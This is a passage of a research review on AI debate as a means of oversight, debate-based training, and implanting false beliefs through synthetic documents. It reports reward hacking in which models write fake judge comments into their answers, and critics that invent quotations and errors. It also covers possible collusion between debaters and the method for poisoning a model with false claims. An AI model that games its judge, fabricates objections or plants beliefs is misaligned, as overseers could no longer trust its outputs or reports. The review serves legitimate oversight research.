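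In a debate, the judge always hears a case for the right answer, but a judge in consultancy hears one only half the time. Two separate statements, one for each side, might have worked as well as a debate, so the study does not show that the debaters' replies to each other made the difference.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested this possibility with AI judges and found that replies added almost nothing. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote a solution and an argument for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then wrote whether it agreed and why. A weaker model received the problem, solution and arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct.

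Nobody assigned the models a side, unlike in most earlier studies. In the consultancy condition, the stronger model argued for its own solution, with no critic. This is a fairer comparison, because a consultant may poorly defend an answer it would not have given.

The researchers scored the judges separately on identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones, then averaged the two scores so that a judge couldn't score well by accepting everything when most solutions were correct. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking instead of just summarising what the debaters said.

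| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
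| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was without arguments. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, and there were only five pairs, the study can't show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's own checking matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions, and a simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the first pair.

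Debate helped only when the critic knew something that the particular judge would otherwise miss. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, since the debater had that advantage in all five pairs, including the two where debate had no effect.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic could show the judge specific evidence, such as an input that made a program fail.

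The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not match this gain, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. For labelling answers, a single independent critique seems to work as well as a full debate and costs less to run. Rebuttals may still be useful for training the debaters, but the experiment did not test this.

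The successful judges' accuracy was also within three points of their critics', so a developer who cared only about accuracy could have used the critic's verdict without a judge. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to say what they thought and weren't told to mislead. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can use good criticism, but leaves open whether it can resist bad criticism.

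### When the judge already has an answer

The most recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), compares people and AI judges directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who wrongly believes these planes never existed is likely to believe other false statements about them, for example that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

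Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human participants were spread across five conditions, and about half the people in each condition began with the wrong general belief about their topic. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy session.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The gap of about nine points between the groups' final scores is probably a better measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point rise.

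After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether they had corrected the underlying belief. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The paper describes this as a benefit that carries over, but the final score was not significantly better than guessing.

People's verdicts after the debate were more often correct when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. A developer could use only these confident verdicts for training, but they made up just 27.6% of the total.

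The results for AI judges are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five judges. In the last two columns, the judge's instructions included a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the trials and false in the rest.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Given a belief, before debate | Given a belief, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
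| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

Three of these gains were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's without a given belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-4o's with one. None of the declines was significant. Small open models did worse. Without a given belief, Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

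Judges instructed to hold a false belief usually kept it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in those trials rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges may have been following instructions, since a model told to believe that supersonic aircraft never existed might stay in that role however good the arguments are. These results are therefore weaker evidence about AI judges than the results from trials where judges weren't given a belief.

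Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave AI judges detailed personas that imitated the study's human participants. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. These scores alone don't show how much the debate helped, because a judge may already have known the answer.

What the judge already knows may explain much of the difference between people and models. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time by itself, and the side that argues better in a debate is right 70% of the time. If the debate goes against the judge's first answer, and the two sources make independent mistakes, the chance that the first answer is right falls from 85% to

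(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 71%

The judge should therefore keep its answer, because always siding with the winner would lower its accuracy to 70%. A judge who is right only 55% of the time should side with the winner, which raises its accuracy to 70%. The same debate can help someone who knows little about a topic and harm a model that knows a lot but is too easily swayed. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic has to be better than the judge to be useful.

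Using several judges might make the verdict more reliable. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together brought no further improvement.

Discussion was riskier for AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more than twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

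## Does training models through debate make their answers more accurate?

Debate training can make a model's answers more accurate, at least in mathematics. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, adding a critic raised the model's peak accuracy by about two percentage points and kept accuracy from falling later in training. But the critic often exaggerated or made things up, and the evidence conflicts on whether the critic also needs training.

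### From verdict to reward

Most debate experiments only measure how often the judge's verdicts are right. Debate training uses the verdict as a reward, with the aim of producing a model that later answers well without a critic or judge.

An inaccurate judge can still provide a useful reward if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But training can make even an accurate judge useless, because the policy has thousands of chances to learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. Only an experiment that includes training can show whether debate prevents this.

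### Training models to win debates

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. One copy of the model defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted from the story.

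The model practised by debating itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers played out the debate from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, whether or not that side was correct.

Arnesen and colleagues found that a judge was right 4 percentage points more often after models were trained to debate. They also trained consultants. The judge sided with the consultants 36% of the time before their training and about half the time after it, but did not become more accurate.

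After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants quoted about 70% less, although this figure varied a lot, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a new judge, the debaters' success with the original judge correlated almost perfectly with their success with the new one (0.98), compared with a correlation of only 0.51 for consultants.

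To find out what the opponent contributed, the researchers also showed the judge arguments from two consultants, one defending each answer, neither of whom saw the other's. The figures are averages over several stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

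Most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. Verdicts were just as accurate in debates with only one turn, where neither side could reply. An opponent may still be useful during training, because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one.

This experiment measured the judge's accuracy, not the accuracy of the model's own answers. The model defended the wrong answer in half of its practice debates, so it also learned to argue for falsehoods.

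### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team, measured the model's own answers. The policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The policy, acting as generator, solved a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The policy, now acting as critic, read the solution and wrote a short critique.
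3. The judge read the problem, solution and critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. If a fraction *r* of the votes favoured the generator, the generator earned *r* and the critic earned 1 − *r*.

For example, if the generator won six of the eight votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The policy learned from both roles, while the judge never changed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

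Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone, without a critic. They also trained a model with rewards from the answer key, to estimate the best result they could expect.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, which are convincing falsehoods, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

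MCC is useful because, when most answers are correct, accuracy can stay fairly high even if the judge accepts most of the wrong ones. In an invented example, a policy gives 74 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. At first, the judge accepts 70 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 88% and its MCC is 0.68. The policy then learns to make its mistakes more convincing, and the judge accepts 72 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 76%, while its MCC falls to 0.23. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

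### Higher accuracy that lasted

The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed a little under half the gap between the judge and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The share of the gap that debate closed is less certain than the improvement itself, because the answer-key result came from a single training run. If the true answer-key figure were 75.9%, the low end of its estimated range, debate would have closed nearly two-thirds of the gap.

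Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy soon began to fall while the judge's approval kept rising. A developer with no answer key would see only the rising approval, so they could not tell when to stop training and would probably end up with a model well below the 72.6% peak. With debate, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This advantage matters most for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research, but Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find empty persuasion harder to recognise in those tasks than in mathematics.

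Some of the stability may have come from slower training. To keep debate stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the generator. A policy that changes more slowly may also take longer to start hacking. However, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not decline after that.

Without a critic, the generator learned to add fake comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The generator also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem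 flawed.

Tricks like these can carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the ability to please the judge transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas a mathematical method may work on only a few. If so, a policy could learn to fool the judge on many problems from just a few where the judge is easy to fool.

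The researchers tried two simpler remedies without a critic, and both did worse than ordinary judge-only training. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, but the generator learned to fool it even faster. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short, numbered steps. This should have made the explanation easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took effort away from solving the problem.

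### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

If debate helps because the judge can't check everything itself, a less capable judge should benefit more. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems alone.

Without a critic, the policy quickly fooled this judge. The judge's reliability declined more slowly with a critique, and more slowly still when the generator could reply to the critique. With both, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had through debate with the normal judge. For the normal judge, a single critique had been enough to keep verdicts stable, and adding a reply had made no difference.

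The arguments were often poor, though. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with bold text, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the generator could reply. Invented quotations may be easier to reject once someone has pointed them out.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did so, and one solution even included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But correct answers still received higher rewards, and the generator soon began to ignore the instruction as it trained. Peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction, and again higher with debate than with the judge alone.

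With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The generator still reached about the same accuracy, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept accepting them. Training had overcome the effect of one misleading instruction but not the other, presumably because inventing errors still helped the critic win.

These were mild tests of deception. A model that gives wrong answers because it was told to may stop more easily than one that has learned to deceive. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides are trying to win. Two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

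### What the critics learned to write

A critic can win by finding a real mistake or by making the judge believe there is one. The critic in these experiments relied too much on the second approach, using bold text and capitals and insisting that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In the early runs with no word limit, the generator's accuracy collapsed.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, and the generator reached similar accuracy under each. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. A word limit hinders the critic more with some flaws than with others. A critic can point to a wrong calculation in one sentence, but may need several paragraphs to explain why a plausible lemma does not apply. If it can't explain the flaw, the judge may accept the solution, and training will then reinforce the mistake.

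Kenton and colleagues found that the critic relied on two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. In most runs, the researchers told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. This is as we would expect, because the critic received no reward for convincing the judge that a solution was correct. Critics with and without the instruction ended up behaving the same way.

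The team accepts some dishonesty from the critic. After training, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer, discarding the critique and any reply. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts, and say debate can work as intended even if the critic lies.

Whether a critic's lies harm training depends on how much they lower the judge's acceptance of correct answers compared with wrong ones. Suppose that, without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the critic's lies reduce these figures to 60% and 20%, the judge is misled about many correct answers, but the advantage of being right doubles from 20 percentage points to 40. If the lies reduce the figures to 10% and 5%, the advantage shrinks to 5 points, and the policy learns much less from each verdict.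 The word limits seem to have kept the critic closer to the first case.

Another concern is that one model played both roles. Even if a developer discards the critic's text, the model keeps what it learned by writing it, so the developer would be using a model that had been rewarded for false accusations. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and left effects on deception to later work. Using a separate model for each role would avoid the problem but require twice the memory.

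The critic's difficulty was sometimes in persuading the judge rather than in recognising mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic to say whether solutions were correct, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly. The judge may have been hard to sway, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct, and is rewarded for explaining why, may still fail to persuade a weaker judge.

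### Does the critic need training?

In a 2026 project by the research group Arcadia Alignment, Gould and others studied this question by selecting among model outputs to imitate training, without changing any model's parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pairing. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the generator and critic each submitted the best of several attempts, as scored by the judge.

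Suppose a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N* solutions. If the generator makes *n* random draws from these and submits the best, the chance that it submits this solution is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. By changing the number of draws, the researchers could increase the pressure on the generator without increasing it on the critic, or the reverse.

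On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on these problems, or on visual puzzles and formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small benefit. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped much more when the researchers averaged the judge's scores across them than when they picked the harshest one.

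The harshest critiques did help on some programming problems, usually because they contained a counterexample. One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The generator had guessed a formula that happened to fit the sample case. After a vague critique that the formula was almost certainly wrong, the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique included a test of the formula on a centre joined to two points. The formula gives 6 for this case, but the right answer according to the critique was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

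The right answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first point and then four more, on average, to reach the other. The formula does fail here, so the verdict was right and the critic had chosen a good test. But the judge relied on a wrong number, and would presumably have rejected the formula even if it had correctly given 5.

Kenton and colleagues, however, regard training the critic as essential, because debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone in their preliminary experiments. The two groups may disagree because Arcadia Alignment's method treats each question separately and only chooses among answers the model already writes. Repeated training can teach a policy a habit that defeats the same critic on every question, and Arcadia acknowledges that its method can't detect such habits.

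*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that such training makes answers more accurate. Models were trained to write eight-sentence biographies while a critic picked out one claim that was likely to be false. An outside checker compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned a point if the claim was false, and the writer earned it otherwise. Persuasive wording could not help the critic, because there was no judge to persuade.

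For Qwen3-8B, the average number of false facts per biography fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while correct facts rose from 22.5 to 24.3. These counts measure truthfulness more directly than accuracy in mathematics does. Wu and colleagues then used the smaller Qwen3-4B to test which parts of the method mattered.

| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
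| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts from the checker | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With a fixed critic, the model avoided false claims in its biographies partly by saying less. Wu and colleagues describe this as evading the critic, although these biographies were just as accurate as those from the model with a trained critic. Training the critic mainly preserved useful information. Evasion was clearer in programming, where the share of the critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a fixed critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one.

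The last row of the table shows that the benefit depended on reliable checks. Elasky and colleagues likewise recommend rewarding critics for objections that someone can test, instead of for disagreement in general. This removes much of the incentive to bluff, but many subjects lack a reliable way to check the objections.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project by Wells and others (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but reward hacking got worse because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Accuracy can still rise in this situation because correct answers can receive more reward than wrong ones even when spurious objections make the judge's verdicts much less reliable.

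Kenton and colleagues think the choice of task explains part of the difference. The model that Wells and others used could already solve most of the problems and recognise most mistakes, so they cut its reasoning to 768 tokens to make room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find, and bluffing may be its best way to increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which both roles had something to learn. They also used more capable models and trained all of the policy's parameters, so it's unclear which difference mattered most.

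Easier tasks also leave less hacking for debate to prevent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, points out that a judge's approval rate can't exceed 100%, so it can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, with its reasoning suppressed so that it made many mistakes. Approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When a similar model could reason and started at about 84% accuracy, approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. An experiment on easy problems may therefore find little benefit from debate.

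When the judge can solve the problems itself, making it commit to its own answer before using the one it is judging may be a simpler remedy than debate. Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers under this rule, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution. The rule would help much less with a judge like the weakened one in the DeepMind experiment, which probably couldn't have solved the problems.

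The models also need to be able to argue well enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed for obfuscated arguments. Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly improved. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimates stayed near 50% even though the estimator could read the relevant passage. Guan and Hou attribute the results to noisy rewards and a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the models could learn from them. They say the results do not refute the theory. Their largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds, and their debates were too short to test whether the method can expose a well-hidden flaw.

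## What does a model learn from false claims that come with plausible reasoning?

A model trained on many texts that support a false claim usually comes to treat the claim as true, sometimes even when the texts contain repeated warnings that it is false. It is much less clear whether such training makes a model dishonest about other things. One model trained on its own plausible but mistaken reasoning hardly changed on unrelated honesty tests, while others trained on insecure code or wrong medical advice changed a lot.

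Misleading critiques can make a model worse at the task they discuss. Kenton and colleagues left open the broader worry that a critic rewarded for false accusations might become dishonest elsewhere. The experiments below address that worry by training models on falsehoods and testing them on something else, though none of them used debate.

### Two possible lessons

Suppose developers train a model on documents arguing that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model might come to believe this. It would then make an honest mistake when it gave the wrong temperature in a recipe and in a program for a smart oven. Or it might learn that stating falsehoods is acceptable, and later misstate a product's safety record while knowing the truth.

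The MASK test of Ren and colleagues can distinguish these outcomes, but a test of factual accuracy can't. "Belief" here means only that the model consistently acts as if a claim were true.

### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which they found could insert all but the most implausible beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the method more thoroughly. It has three steps:

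1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. A language model uses this description to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, then revises them.
3. The researchers mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train another model to predict the text.

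Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Generating them cost roughly $80. This kind of training has no verdicts, so the model learns directly from the text, as a policy does when it learns to write critiques.

The documents contain plenty of plausible reasoning. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The description the documents were based on cited an invented researcher, brain scans and an analysis of 14 million trades. When a user later asked the trained model to improve a trading program, it built the theory into the program and cited the invented research as evidence.

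Developers also use the method on real products. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents that reflect the principles it wants the model to follow.

### How deeply the claims took hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they tried to implant the claims either by persuading the model through its instructions or by editing the parts of the model that store particular facts. They tested whether the model used each claim in other tasks, whether it defended the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

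Models trained on the documents used most of the claims even in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, learning a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Persuasive instructions had similar effects, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Directly editing the model mostly failed.

The document-trained models were much harder to talk out of their beliefs. Telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles lowered their belief only slightly. In four-turn arguments with Claude Sonnet 4, they usually kept their position and often tried to persuade Claude.

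More reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues instructed a trained Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position in no more than about 10% of cases. On the cake question, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues used probes on the model's activity. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true. To build a stricter probe, they then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

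| Kind of claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | In no case |
| Recent event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Plausible technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
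| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A probe can detect a false claim for reasons other than the model disbelieving it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

Models also acted inconsistently on beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

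Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B. These words appeared when a document-trained model processed false claims it had not been trained on, but not when it processed the one it had been trained on. By this measure, learning one falsehood did not make the model accept others.

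However, these models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a river the researchers had made up. This makes them less truthful, though it is not a sign of dishonesty. It might have happened because the synthetic documents are full of invented people and institutions.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt. They then put new false claims in the prompt. The share of answers that treated the new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model sometimes invented authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. So a model can learn to defend whatever claim it is given, at least when the prompt marks the claim in a way familiar from training.

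### Plausibility matters more than the source

Slocum and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a model came to believe a false claim was how likely it considered the claim before training. On most tests, this explained close to 60% of the variation between claims. More plausible claims also needed less text. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but further documents kept strengthening belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

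The apparent credibility of the source hardly mattered. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and belief in the claims stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it made the documents more generic.

Stating the claim directly, keeping every document consistent with the same underlying story, and varying the documents all helped. Paraphrases of the original description were enough to make a model repeat a claim, but the model needed many different kinds of document before it used the claim in indirect reasoning.

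A plausible mistake that recurs in feedback, always with the same justification, is therefore more worrying than an absurd one. But feedback collections seldom contain thousands of texts about a single claim. None of these comparisons tested the claim without the reasons, so they don't show how much of the belief came from the plausible reasoning and how much from repetition.

### Claims that the documents mark as false

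Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling false documents would keep a model from believing them. They added a notice to every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer notice listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

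In May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and others tested heavier warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They began and ended each document with several sentences explaining that the story was fabricated, and in some versions they also put warnings around every sentence about the claim. They asked the trained models 50 questions about each claim. They call the result Negation Neglect.

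| What the model learned from | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 2.5% |
| Documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents that negate the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large recent model. When the model only read the documents and their warnings in its prompt, without training on them, its belief in the false claims was 15.3%. It could evidently understand the warnings, but training on the same words had nearly the opposite effect.

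Mayne and others tried other labels, describing claims as fictional or giving them a 3% chance of being true, but a smaller Qwen model's belief in the claims still rose from 12% to more than 97% in every case. They also trained models on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, with a warning not to respond that way. One model became misaligned about as often as it did without the warnings, though this did not happen with every model.

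These results are more extreme than those of Slocum and colleagues, whose notices did weaken belief in the least plausible claims. Mayne and others used newer models and changed how they generated documents, which they think made the claims easier to implant.

### Why the warnings fail

Mayne and others suggest that models are biased towards treating a claim in their training text as true. To test this, they trained a model on heavily labelled documents about a 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius, along with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as it did without those answers, but still denied the eruption. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

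So a model can learn what the documents say without believing them, but it does not stay that way under ordinary training. The explanation is partial, because the researchers don't know where the bias comes from.

The effect also can't be equally strong in all training. Models trained on the Harry Potter novels still describe Hogwarts as fictional, probably because many other texts discuss it as fiction. A few false stories in a large, varied training set may do much less harm than thousands of documents about one false claim.

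Three changes prevented belief, or nearly did:

- putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold"
- training on conversations with an instruction to pretend that a false description was true, as Slocum and colleagues did
- describing the claim in the user's message, which the model reads but does not learn to write

The last of these, from a short experiment by Mayne and others, might work because it makes the training update smaller. When a model gives the next word a probability *p*, the standard update pushes up that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.99 for a false word with a probability of 1%, but only 0.10 if the user's message has already stated the claim and raised the probability to 90%. A warning inside the document may not help in this way, because the model also has to learn to write the warning, which repeats the claim.

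These experiments did not test critiques, but if their results carry over, writing "The treaty was not signed in 1815" would be safer than repeating the whole mistaken argument and then calling it wrong. The position of the false claim would matter too. When a policy is trained to write critiques, its faulty answer is usually in the input rather than in the text it learns to produce, so it should be somewhat less likely to learn the error.

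### Training a model on its own mistaken reasoning

In July 2026, David Africa and Jacob Pfau tested whether plausible false reasoning makes a model dishonest in general. They wanted falsehoods that a model produces naturally, on questions with known answers, so they used 400 posts from a collection of blogs that records each author's gender.

Qwen 2.5 32B read each post, cited evidence such as word choice and topic, and had to state the author's gender even if it was unsure. It was wrong 29% of the time. In one case it wrote that the phrase "Come to daddy!" was more typical of male speech and that the humour seemed male, then answered "female".

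Africa and Pfau turned these responses into two pairs of training sets.

| Training set | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| True, filtered | From posts the model got right | Right |
| False, filtered | From posts the model got wrong | Wrong |
| True, overwritten | From the 284 posts the model got right | Right |
| False, overwritten | The same reasoning, unchanged | Flipped to the wrong gender |

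The filtered false set contains natural mistakes, with the reasoning that led to them. But its posts differ from those in the true set and may be harder. The overwritten sets differ only in the final answer, so the comparison between them is cleaner. However, the reasoning in the false version often supports the opposite answer, which makes it less plausible.

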